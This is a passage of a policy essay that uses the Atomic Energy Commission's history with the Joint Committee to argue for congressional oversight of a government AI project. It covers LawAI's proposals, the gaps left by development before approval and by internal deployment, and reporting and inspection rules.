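The Joint Committee had its own staff and a stronger legal claim to the AEC's records than the Commons committee has to Anthropic's, yet the AEC withheld evidence from it. The committee was also a poor check on the AEC's enthusiasm, because for years many of its members wanted reactors built faster. Until about 1970, no other congressional committee seriously challenged its control of nuclear policy. A government AI project should therefore answer to at least two committees, including one with no responsibility for competing with China.

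LawAI proposes that Congress create its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure facilities for examining classified systems. Congress would also have to approve certain government uses of AI in advance, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. These measures would help legislators understand what the executive was doing. But LawAI would let agencies develop and test AI for these uses without that approval, so that they had something to show Congress. A government laboratory could therefore speed up its research a great deal before it needed congressional approval. Internal deployment creates a similar gap in laws for private developers.

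Congress could close this gap by requiring a government project to report the same measurements of research speed as private companies, and by letting inspectors take their findings to congressional committees without the project director's consent. Such rules would be easier to pass before a takeover than after one, because a national project in the middle of a race would have powerful supporters and could classify the evidence its critics needed.
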